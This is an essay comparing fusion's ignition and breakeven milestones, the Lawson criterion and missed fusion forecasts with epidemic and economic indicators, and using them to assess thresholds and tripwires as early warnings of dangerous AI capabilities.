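# Threshold milestones as warnings of dangerous AI capabilities: what the fusion record suggests

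## Milestones, thresholds and leading indicators

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have tried since the 1950s to generate electricity from it, and they have set themselves goals in exact physical units. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want similarly measurable thresholds, whose crossing would warn that AI systems are about to become able to do serious harm. Fusion is a useful comparison because it had measurable thresholds and its forecast dates were still wrong.

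The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, began operating in 2009. Its central purpose was ignition, which the US National Academies had defined as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered. Computer models predicted that this would take about 1.7 megajoules of laser energy, and the laser could deliver 1.8, as Harris (2017) recounts in *The long road to ignition*. The ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without success. By 2016, government reviewers doubted whether NIF would ever achieve ignition in its existing form, according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). NIF met the National Academies' definition on 5 December 2022, with a shot that produced about 1.5 times as much energy as the laser delivered. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) note in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a shot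 in August 2021 had already met a rival definition, based on how strongly the fuel heats itself.

The exact definitions mostly helped physicists agree after the fact. Once the energy figures were in, they could say which definition a shot had met, but the definition hadn't helped them judge how much unknown physics stood in the way. In fusion, a late arrival costs money and tests people's patience. With a dangerous AI capability, the harmful surprise is an early arrival, so a threshold that only settles arguments afterwards is much less useful.

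An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a training process has adjusted using large amounts of data. Developers do not program its abilities one by one, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that most evaluations at the time used tasks far easier than causing the harm they stood in for. It is therefore reassuring when a model fails such a test, but a pass does not show whether the model could cause the harm.

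A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, whether through a malicious user, a system with aims its makers did not intend, or a malfunction. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses roughly this definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy, and adds that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after release.

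### Five terms that come apart

A milestone is a described achievement that observers can agree has or has not happened, such as a child's first unaided steps. A threshold is a value of a measured quantity that people take to separate two situations, such as the 23 kilograms above which an airline charges extra for a suitcase.

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before an event to allow preparation, like a barometer that falls before a storm. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. If the barometer drops at noon and the storm breaks at six, the lead time is six hours. A tripwire is a threshold that people set in advance, agreeing that someone must act if it is crossed. For example, parents might agree to phone the doctor if their child's temperature reaches 39°C.

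Each of these can occur without the others. A child's first steps are a milestone but not a threshold, because they involve no measured quantity. The suitcase limit is a threshold but not a warning. A barometer is a leading indicator, but no reading on it obliges anyone to act. A town whose flood plan starts when water enters the houses has a tripwire with no lead time. NIF's 2022 shot was a milestone and crossed a threshold, but it was not a tripwire, because nobody had promised to do anything when it happened.

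The Leading Economic Index illustrates several of these terms. Published by the Conference Board, a US business research group, it combines ten measurements and tends to turn about seven months before the economy does, which makes it a leading indicator. The Conference Board adds two thresholds to turn it into a recession warning: the index must have fallen by more than 4 percent over six months, and most of its components must be weakening. This rule would become a tripwire if, say, a central bank committed itself to cutting interest rates whenever the warning appeared.

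AI companies often write "threshold" where "tripwire" would be clearer. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), used "Capability Threshold" to mean a prespecified level of ability that signals both higher risk and a need for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls the ability itself a tripwire. It is the "if" in an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have certain safeguards in place once a model can do a certain thing.

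### Conventional and dynamical thresholds

A pan of water on the stove gets hotter until it nears 100°C, when further heat turns the water into steam instead of raising its temperature. This is a dynamical threshold, a value at which the system's behaviour changes. Chang (2007) points out in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* that even pure water at normal pressure boils at temperatures that vary by several degrees, depending partly on the vessel and the dissolved air. A dynamical threshold can therefore be real even if its exact value varies.

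A speed limit, by contrast, is a conventional threshold, a value that people chose to mark but at which the system's behaviour does not change. The International Transport Forum cites a model in which each 1 percent rise in average speed brings about 4 percent more fatal crashes. On that model, where the limit is 50 km/h, a rise in average speed from 49 to 50 km/h adds roughly 8 percent to fatal crashes, and so does a rise from 50 to 51.

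A threshold can be set by convention and still have reasons behind it. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, starts from the forces a human body can survive. It gives 30 km/h as reasonable where cars mix with pedestrians and cyclists, 50 km/h where side collisions are likely, and 70 km/h on rural roads with no median barrier.

Epidemics supply the dynamical threshold that matters most for later comparisons. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Above 1 the outbreak grows by itself, and below 1 it shrinks, as King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain. Ackland, Ackland and colleagues (2022), in *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data*, write the relation as

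growth rate = (R − 1) / τ

where τ is the generation time, roughly the time from one infection to the next. Suppose τ is five days and 1,000 people are infected. If R stays at 0.9, infections fall by about 2 percent a day, and after a hundred days some 135 people are infected. At 1.1 they rise by about 2 percent a day, and the figure is around 7,400.

In the formula, the growth rate moves smoothly through zero as R passes 1, so hospitals look the same on the day of the crossing as they did the day before. The crossing changes where the process is heading, but anyone who waits for a visible break will probably conclude that there was no threshold.

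People often set a conventional threshold short of a dynamical one. An essay on planetary limits at Dialogue Earth gives the example of the North Atlantic circulation, which could switch suddenly once enough fresh water flows into it. The ocean's physics determines that critical level, but people judge how close to it they are willing to go, and the boundary they draw is a conventional threshold some way short of it. Where there is no dynamical threshold, as with driving speed, people have to set the limit by how much harm they will accept, and shifting it slightly changes the harm only slightly.

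People who make predictions about AI often assume a dynamical threshold without identifying it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, advised in 2026 that anyone who expects a "phase change" should say which milestone will trigger it and why. Explaining why a milestone would trigger the change is harder than naming the milestone, and a warning threshold needs that explanation, among other things.

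### Four conditions for a useful warning

A threshold is useful as a warning if it meets four conditions:

1. People can measure the quantity.
2. A theory links the quantity to the outcome they worry about.
3. They can read their distance from the threshold while they are still below it.
4. The crossing comes early enough for them to act.

How easily R can be measured depends largely on how it is defined. Ackland and colleagues observe that if R means the number of people whom today's newly infected patients will eventually infect, nobody can know it today. They instead define it from the current growth in reported cases. If testing catches a constant fraction of infections, that fraction cancels out and the estimate of R is still right.

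It is usually harder to tell whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check. Companies also define thresholds differently. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm to expect from it, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Setting a number doesn't solve these problems by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits one threshold for automated AI research with a fairly precise figure for faster progress, but faults the company for not indicating how it would measure the speedup.

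NIF shows how a milestone can mislead when the theory behind it is incomplete. Laser energy was easy to measure and to compare with the 1.7 megajoules in the models. The laser reached that energy but the fuel did not ignite, because, in the reviewers' judgment, the computer codes lacked important physics. Laser energy measured the laser's progress well, but it could show how close ignition was only if the codes were right.

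Pass-or-fail milestones are poor at showing how far away a threshold is. A cook who reads 60°C on a thermometer knows that the water has about 40 degrees to go, but "has not walked yet" is equally true of a newborn and of a child who will walk tomorrow. Researchers can sometimes estimate the distance indirectly, even when they don't know where the threshold lies. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* explains that a system gradually losing its stability recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so a lengthening recovery suggests that the threshold is nearer. This method suits only transitions in which stability erodes gradually, and according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, its power depends on the length of the data series and the frequency of readings. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger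 and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show such signals but never go through the transition.

Whether a crossing comes early enough depends on how fast the process runs and how long people need to respond. King and colleagues illustrate the speed with an empty Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, and the number of drops doubles every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but at five minutes it is only about 1.5 percent full. If shutting off the water takes two minutes, someone has to start by minute four, when the pool holds about 830 litres, or 0.02 percent of its volume, and looks almost empty.

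Watching the water level is therefore a poor way to guard the pool, and it is much better to watch whether the amount of water is doubling. The reproduction number, R, is attractive for the same reason. Ackland and colleagues call it a leading indicator because it can exceed 1 long before cases, hospital admissions and deaths reach critical levels.

### False comfort and false alarm

Even R can mislead when health officials average it over groups that differ. Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*. If two regions contribute equally to the spread, and R is 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other, the national figure is exactly 1. Officials would normally read that as stable, although infections in the first region are climbing. This is a case of false comfort, where no threshold is reported as crossed although the danger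 is present or near.

Officials could instead go by the worst region. That removes the blind spot, but Parag and colleagues found that it also magnifies chance fluctuations, so stable regions look as if they are growing. The result is a false alarm, a report that a threshold has been crossed when there is no danger. Parag and colleagues propose a compromise that gives more weight to groups with a higher R, which comes to 1.25 in the two-region example.

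The Conference Board's index produced a false alarm about a US recession. The group announced in July 2022 that one was coming, and in December Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, expected it to begin around the turn of the year. Burns (2024) reported for Reuters that the group repeated the warning every month until February 2024. Output, employment and consumer spending grew faster than trend throughout.

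## What fusion's milestones measure

The Conference Board based its recession rule on patterns in earlier recessions. Fusion researchers have a firmer guide, a calculation of when hot fuel will keep itself hot. J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, made the first version in a 1955 report that stayed secret until 1957. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) added heating and cooling effects that Lawson had left out and used the expanded calculation to compare experiments from more than half a century.

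### The Lawson criterion

Most fusion experiments aim at the reaction between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have come loose from the nuclei. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they produce a neutron and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy and usually flies straight out of the plasma because it has no electric charge. The alpha particle carries the remaining fifth. Because it is charged, it tends to stay in the plasma and heat it.

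A wood fire works in a similar way. Most of its warmth goes into the room, and it keeps burning only if enough of the heat returns to the logs. For fusion fuel, physicists can write down what "enough" means. In each cubic metre of plasma:

heating by alpha particles = (n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E

loss by radiation = C × n² × √T

loss by conduction = 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and T is the temperature. Half the nuclei are deuterium and half tritium, so the number of possible pairs grows as n/2 times n/2, which gives the n²/4. The reactivity, ⟨σv⟩, measures how readily such a pair fuses at a given temperature, and E is the energy of one alpha particle.

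The plasma radiates X-rays when electrons swerve past nuclei. Like fusion, this takes two particles, so the loss also grows with n² (C is a constant). Conduction drains the plasma's stored heat, 3nT, over the energy confinement time, τ. Confinement time measures how well the plasma is insulated, so a thermos flask would have a longer one than a tin mug.

The fuel can keep itself hot when the alpha heating at least equals the two losses added together. Dividing that balance by n² and rearranging it gives the Lawson criterion for ignition:

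nτ ≥ 3T / (⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T)

Everything on the right depends only on temperature. At each temperature, then, the fuel needs a certain density multiplied by confinement time, and a machine may reach that product with dense fuel held briefly or thin fuel held for longer. Physicists usually give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each worth about 11.6 million degrees. With standard reaction rates, the formula gives these values:

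| Temperature (keV) | Millions of °C | Required nτ (s/m³) | The same, multiplied by T (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 10 | 116 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| 14 | 162 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| 26 | 302 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 50 | 580 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²² |

Below about 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, the fuel cannot ignite at any density or confinement time. Radiation removes more heat than the alpha particles supply, and compressing the fuel further doesn't help because both rates grow with the square of the density. At 5 keV ignition is possible in principle, but the required product of density and confinement time is about twenty times what it is at 26 keV, where the requirement is lowest.

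These are ideal figures. Real plasmas are cooler towards the edge and contain impurities that radiate, so they usually need more.

The two main kinds of fusion machine use very different densities and confinement times to raise the product. ITER, the large magnetic device under construction in France, should hold a plasma far thinner than air, with about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, and keep its heat in for 3.7 seconds. NIF's lasers crush the fuel to more than a hundred billion times that density, and in the August 2021 shot it burned for 89 trillionths of a second.

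### The triple product

Researchers often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get the triple product, shown in the last column of the table. Ignition requires a triple product of at least about 3 × 10²¹, and this minimum occurs at 14 keV. Researchers aim for roughly 10 to 20 keV in magnetic devices because the devices need the least pressure in that range, and high pressure is hard to hold with magnets.

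The triple product is convenient to chart because it is a single number, but it doesn't show whether the fuel is hot enough. In their 2025 update, Wurzel and Hsu warn readers to look closely at the temperature behind any triple-product claim, because higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor time can make up for fuel that is too cold. One of their examples is MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Its triple product reached the level that their chart marks as breakeven for magnetic devices, but that mark assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, and MagLIF's fuel was at 2.6 keV.

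Fuel can also be hotter than is useful. The American TFTR holds the triple product record among tokamaks (ring-shaped magnetic devices) because its plasma exceeded 40 keV in the 1990s. Yet the European JET came closer to breakeven, releasing 0.64 times the heating energy supplied, compared with TFTR's best of 0.27.

### Where to count the energy

Those last figures are values of gain, written Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied. Gain depends heavily on where one measures the supplied energy. Scientific gain is based on the energy that enters the experiment itself, meaning the heating power that crosses into a magnetic device's vessel or the laser light that reaches a target. A scientific gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. Facility gain, or wall-plug gain, is based on the electricity that the installation draws.

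At NIF, the gain depends greatly on where the input energy is counted, because energy is lost at every stage. According to Hurricane (2024), the chief scientist of Livermore's laser fusion programme, 300 to 400 megajoules (MJ) of electricity goes into the capacitor banks and 1 to 1.9 MJ of laser light comes out. Only 0.15 to 0.25 MJ reaches the fuel capsule's surface as X-rays, and 0.01 to 0.02 MJ gets into the fuel. The August 2021 shot therefore has at least four correct gain figures, any of which could appear in a headline. The gain is about 76 counted at the fuel, 5.8 at the capsule, 0.72 at the laser light and roughly 0.004 at the capacitors.

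A power plant has to do more than break even. It must turn heat into electricity and feed some of that electricity back into its own equipment. If h is the fraction of heat that becomes electricity, and e is the fraction of the returned electricity that becomes plasma heating or laser light, then the plant can just supply itself when

h × e × (Q + 1) = 1

Wurzel and Hsu set h at 0.4, which is typical of steam turbines. At that value, a magnetic device with an e of 0.7 could power itself at a scientific gain of about 2.6, but a laser device with an e of 0.1 would need a gain of 24. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion technology institute, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* in June 2026 that a laser plant would need a gain of about 15. With the same turbines, that implies a laser about 16 percent efficient. A plant needs a higher gain to have electricity to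 sell, and Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is about 20 for magnetic devices and 100 for lasers.

At the other extreme, they also consider a machine that recovers 95 percent of its heat as electricity and returns it to the plasma at 90 percent efficiency. It could generate net electricity at a scientific gain of only 0.5. So a gain of 1 is neither sufficient for a power plant nor, in principle, necessary.

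### Breakeven and ignition

It is also worth asking whether anything happens to the plasma at breakeven. Take a magnetic device that runs steadily on 10 megawatts from its heaters. At Q = 1, fusion releases another 10 megawatts, but only the alpha particles' fifth of it, 2 megawatts, stays in the plasma. Fusion therefore supplies 2 of the 12 megawatts heating the plasma, or about 17 percent. For any gain, fusion's share of the heating is

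(Q/5) / (1 + Q/5) = Q / (Q + 5)

The share of plasma heating that comes from fusion's alpha particles is 50 percent at Q = 5 and 67 percent at Q = 10, ITER's target. It rises from 16.5 to 16.8 percent between Q = 0.99 and Q = 1.01. Breakeven, at Q = 1, is a conventional threshold, since the plasma behaves the same way on both sides of it.

At ignition, fusion reactions supply 100 percent of the plasma's heating. The external heaters supply nothing, so Q, the ratio of fusion power to external heating power, becomes infinite. If operators switch off the heaters, a plasma below ignition cools, while one beyond it keeps heating itself. Ignition is therefore a dynamical threshold, which makes it a much better candidate than milestones at finite Q for comparison with AI systems that improve their own successors.

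The reproduction number in an epidemic behaves much the same way. If R is below 1 in a country, each imported infection starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R) infections before it dies out. In the plasma, each megawatt from the heaters sustains 1/(1 − self-heating share) megawatts of total heating, which is 1.2 at a gain of 1, 2 at a gain of 5 and 3 at a gain of 10. In both cases the multiplication rises slowly at first, then without limit as the process nears the point where it needs no outside supply.

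Laser fusion complicates this distinction, because breakeven in a laser machine is decent evidence of ignition. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that only about 0.6 percent of the laser energy ends up as heat in the small central region where the burn starts. To release as much energy as the laser delivered, the fuel has to multiply that heat more than a hundredfold, and in practice only igniting fuel can do that. The link between breakeven and ignition therefore depends on the machine's inefficiency. In a magnetic device, a gain of 1 is far short of ignition.

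### The shots of August 2021 and December 2022

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal can about a centimetre tall. The inside of the can gives off X-rays, which burn away the surface of a diamond capsule two millimetres across. This drives the rest of the capsule inwards at around 400 kilometres a second, compressing the deuterium and tritium inside. If about a tenth of the fuel gets hot enough, the burn can spread to the remainder before everything flies apart.

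In March 2021 a shot with 1.91 MJ of laser light released 0.145 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of less than 0.08. The team then made some fairly modest changes. They narrowed the openings through which X-rays escaped from the can, used a thinner tube to fill the capsule, made capsules with fewer defects and kept the laser near peak power for longer. On 8 August they fired 1.92 MJ, almost the same energy as before, and the fuel released 1.37 MJ.

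That was eight times NIF's previous record and more than twice what the team had expected, as Abu-Shawareb, Acree, Adams and colleagues (2022) report in *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*. They attribute the result to the fuel passing a tipping point, where alpha particles heated it faster than it lost heat. The hotter fuel fused faster, which heated it further, until it blew itself apart. Physicists have formulated the Lawson criterion for laser fusion in several slightly different ways. The shot met all nine versions the team tested, although its scientific gain was still only 0.72.

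As the experiments crossed a dynamical threshold, small improvements to the input produced a ninefold jump in the output within five months. The next jump was similar but smaller. For the shot of 5 December 2022, the team used about 8 percent more laser energy and a capsule about 7 percent thicker, according to *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters* (Osolin, 2024). The yield more than doubled, and the scientific gain passed 1 for the first time in any controlled fusion experiment.

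NIF set its latest record on 7 April 2025, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes in its annual report:

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Scientific gain | Fusion energy as a share of 300–400 MJ of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.3–0.5% |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 0.8–1.1% |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 | 2.2–2.9% |

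The figures in the last column are rough. In Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, the laboratory's Mark Herrmann says the December 2022 shot used 300 MJ of electricity and returned 1 percent of it. The researchers Osolin quotes say the facility typically consumes 100 times the laser energy, which would be nearer 200 MJ. By either figure, the best shot so far returned less than 5 percent of the electricity it used. NIF's designers chose the laser that would give the best chance of ignition for research, much of it on nuclear weapons, and were never trying to make that percentage large.

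The record shot used a target design that had earlier yielded about 5 MJ. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Even in shots that ignite, small differences in target or laser quality evidently make large differences in yield, so one shot's yield, even when measured well, only roughly predicts the next.

In June 2026 the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, still spoke of gains "of over four". The laboratory has lowered the maximum laser energy to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn optics. It also plans to upgrade the laser to 2.6 MJ, which it thinks would make yields above 30 MJ possible. A yield of 30 MJ would mean a gain of about 11.5, still below Ma's figure for a plant that powers itself.

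### Several meanings of "ignition"

The two rival dates for ignition at NIF are sixteen months apart. The later one is when fusion energy first exceeded laser energy, which a National Academies committee chose as its definition of ignition in 1997 because physicists had not agreed on one. The US Department of Energy adopted the same definition, as Hurricane explains in a lecture that lists it alongside the Lawson criterion. The committee used "ignition", the name of a dynamical threshold, for a threshold set by convention that most fusion physicists call scientific breakeven.

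The laboratory's accounts of the August 2021 shot changed accordingly. In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) described its researchers as "at the threshold of achieving fusion ignition". In August 2022, when the physics papers came out, the news article *Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment* (2022) credited the same shot with "achieving scientific ignition" and used the word "threshold" for gain instead. In February 2024 Osolin, writing for the laboratory, again described the 2021 shot as reaching the threshold of ignition, and dated ignition itself to December 2022.

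None of this involved a dispute about the measurements. The December shot ended the practical problem by meeting every definition in use at NIF, as the shot's lead designer, Kritcher (2023), pointed out in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*.

The confusion between breakeven and ignition has continued even though the problem has passed. *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* (Lashanlo, 2026), a primer for policymakers from the same laboratory, treats ignition as another name for a gain above 1 and explains the Lawson criterion as the condition for getting more energy out than went into heating the fuel. Both descriptions merge breakeven with ignition. A government that had promised to act "when fusion ignites" could have spent those sixteen months arguing about whether it had to act yet.

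The meaning of "Lawson criterion" has changed. Wurzel and Hsu used it in their original paper for the ignition condition, as most people do, but their update clarifies that this was too loose. Ignition has two separate requirements, one on temperature and one on density multiplied by time, so they now prefer the plural "criteria". Lawson's title referred to criteria for "a useful thermonuclear reactor", which meant a gain of 2. He assumed that a plant could convert a third of its energy into useful form. With a gain of 2, three units of energy leave the fuel for each unit put in, and converting a third of that provides just enough to supply the next unit. Since people can mean either set of criteria, Wurzel and Hsu advise specifying which is meant.

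### Sixty years of experiments on a chart

Wurzel and Hsu's main chart plots density multiplied by confinement time against temperature. Each experiment is a point, and curves in the upper right mark the conditions for various gains and for ignition. The chart shows how far a machine is from the goal and whether it lacks heat, density or insulation. A second chart tracks the record triple product over time, and the 2025 update adds a third for scientific gain.

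On these charts, the triple product rose about forty-thousand-fold, from about 2 × 10¹⁶ in the Soviet tokamak T-3 in 1969 to nearly 8 × 10²⁰ in TFTR in the mid-1990s. No later tokamak in the compilation has beaten TFTR's result. JET reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997, but 0.33 and 0.37 in its final campaigns with deuterium and tritium, in 2021 and 2023. Those campaigns had other aims, such as longer pulses, and set records for total fusion energy. Anyone who had extended the trend from 1969 to 1995 would have expected ignition soon afterwards. The charts are a good measure of how far fusion is from ignition, but they can't show how fast it will get there, which is part of why fusion missed its predicted dates.

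Wurzel and Hsu also caution that the Lawson criterion is "only one of many equally important factors" in judging whether a fusion concept will become a commercial source of energy. A plant needs materials that survive the neutrons, a supply of tritium, parts that workers can reach and replace, a licence, and a price that customers will pay. Most private companies have chosen designs with lower results on the chart, expecting them to be cheaper or easier to build.

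In laser fusion, gain doesn't measure how often the laser can fire. Budil said that NIF can run at most one fusion experiment a week, and usually no more than one a month. A power plant would have to fire ten times a second and use about a million targets a day. NIF could multiply its gain several times over without getting any closer to that rate.

### Ignition and breakeven as warnings

The first of the four conditions for a useful warning is that the threshold can be measured, and both fusion thresholds do well on it. For breakeven, researchers need only the fusion energy and the laser energy. For ignition, they must infer the pressure and heat losses of a speck of plasma that lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second. The August 2021 shot was so much brighter than expected that it saturated some instruments and damaged electronics. But nine formulations of the ignition criterion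 gave the same result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one disputed choice.

The theory behind ignition is also strong. It explains why the fuel should behave differently past the threshold, and the fuel did. Breakeven has no such theory behind it and is only a comparison of two energies that people found meaningful. No theory links either threshold to affordable electricity, the outcome most of the public cares about.

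The Lawson approach is useful for judging how far an experiment remains below the threshold, but the choice of measure matters a great deal. To someone following the gain in March 2021, when it was less than 0.08, breakeven would have looked remote, perhaps decades off. Yet by the figures that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report, the March shot already roughly matched the August one in triple product, which is proportional to the fuel's pressure multiplied by the duration of the burn. The March shot was cooler, at about 5.5 keV against nearly 11, and ignition requires a much higher triple product at the lower temperature. The triple product alone would therefore have made the threshold look too close, while gain made it look too far away. Temperature and density-times-duration have to be read together, as the main chart allows.

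Gain is misleading here because it measures output, while the quantities in the Lawson criterion measure what causes that output. Even with those quantities, the NIF team could not predict the August yield to within a factor of two.

At NIF, ignition came sixteen months before breakeven, a respectable lead time for anyone who wanted to prepare for a gain of 1. Within a single shot there is no lead time, because the laser has typically been off for about a billionth of a second by the time the fuel burns, and the runaway takes only tens of trillionths of a second. Nobody at NIF needs to step in, because the fuel scatters and the burn stops.

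## Why fusion missed its dates

To predict when fusion will reach a threshold, a forecaster needs to know how much progress remains and how fast researchers will make it. The Lawson criterion gives the first, at least for the plasma itself, but not the second. In the mid-1990s the best triple product was about a quarter of the lowest value at which fuel can ignite, and it had doubled roughly every 20 months since 1969. At that pace tokamaks would have reached that value around 1998. They still haven't, largely because governments didn't build the bigger machine that was supposed to come next.

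### Six predictions and their outcomes

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Nuckolls and colleagues, 1972 | Laser fusion can break even with about 1,000 joules of laser energy | It took 2.05 million joules, in December 2022 |
| US government plan, 1976 | A demonstration power plant in 1998, if funding rises steeply | Funding fell short, and no such plant exists |
| NIF's ignition campaign | Ignition by September 2012 | August 2021 or December 2022, depending on the definition |
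| ITER's member governments, 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | Research due to start in 2034 |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity in 2024 | Missed, and Helion has since lowered the goal |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | Its SPARC machine passes scientific breakeven by 2025 | Still under assembly in August 2026 |

ITER's date for first plasma moved from 2016 to about 2020 and then to 2025. In 2024 the project scheduled research to start in 2034, with deuterium and tritium to follow in 2039. Comparing 2034 with 2016 slightly overstates the delay, because the new schedule skips a brief early test and starts with a more complete machine. Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, blames equipment problems for the delays and thinks that a power plant based on ITER's results could not run before the 2050s.

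Helion, a startup in Washington state, planned for its Polaris prototype to reach net electricity, meaning that it would generate more electricity than it consumes. Helion now aims only at "demonstrating electricity from fusion", according to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. The new goal requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity. Helion says the old term "was not well defined". The company has also removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Orion will now "begin initial operations" that year, a phrase Helion does not define, and an executive acknowledged that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030.

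SPARC is a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building near Boston. In August 2026 the company's chief executive called SPARC "about 80% complete", according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). The company's head of content, Shankland (2026), writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it expects to switch SPARC on "in coming months", but gives no date for breakeven.

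### Unknown physics

Nuckolls, a physicist at Livermore, underestimated the laser energy that fusion would need by a factor of about 2,000. The 1972 calculation assumed that a laser could squeeze the fuel smoothly to 10,000 times its liquid density. In Livermore's Shiva laser, finished in 1977, the infrared light produced fast electrons that heated the fuel too early and made it harder to compress. The laboratory switched to ultraviolet light, then found that small bumps on a capsule grow during the implosion and spoil it. Each discovery raised physicists' estimates of the laser energy they needed.

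By the time of NIF's ignition campaign, researchers had estimated the required laser energy nearly correctly. The shot that broke even in 2022 used only about a fifth more energy than the computer models had called for, but it came ten years late. The implosions of 2012 were lopsided, and capsule material mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it, so most of the remaining work was on targets and pulse shapes.

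The Lawson criterion remained valid throughout. Physicists knew how hot and dense the fuel had to be, and for how long, but not how large a laser or how good a capsule they needed to achieve those conditions. A threshold defined by plasma conditions measures only how far the plasma is from meeting them. Physicists also had to estimate what equipment would close that gap, and those estimates were wrong because they depended on physics that was not yet understood.

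Helion may have a problem of the same kind. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026 that question its approach. The plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and the physicist Karl Lackner found that they probably can't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than past machines did, and before the nuclei cool. The company publishes less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders have trouble judging the reply.

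SPARC's claim to rely on known physics is stronger. Tokamaks have been measured for decades, and the design aims at a gain above 10, so the plasma could perform much worse than the models predict and still exceed breakeven, a gain of 1. That margin makes breakeven likely once the machine works properly, but it is weaker evidence about when that will be. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments have typically needed 10 to 15 years after being switched on to approach peak performance. Becker notes that none of the companies' timelines include such a period.

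### Funding below plan

The 1976 forecast is the one that people most often quote unfairly. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the agency that then ran US energy research, described five possible programmes, which it called "Logics", each with its own level of funding. Four of them had a target date:

| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
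|---|---|---|
| Logic I, research at a steady level | Possibly never | – |
| Logic II, moderate growth | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| Logic V, maximum effort | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

The planners in effect measured the remaining work in dollars. Logics II to IV cost nearly the same in total, and the reactor's date depended on how quickly Congress paid. Physics mattered less in their estimates: within Logic III, better or worse results than expected moved the date only to 1995 or 2005.

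Logic III needed the annual budget to grow from $304 million in 1977 to $755 million in 1982, but it didn't. In 1984, when funding was close to its peak, the programme received about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 money. Logic III had called for $648 million that year. By the late 1990s the programme was getting less in real terms than in 1976. Logic III had warned that the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding were "finally decided by others", and those others lost some of their interest as the oil crisis passed. Office of Energy Research (1985), a later plan for the US programme, described the aim as "a future energy option", whereas the 1976 goal had been to demonstrate commercial power stations.

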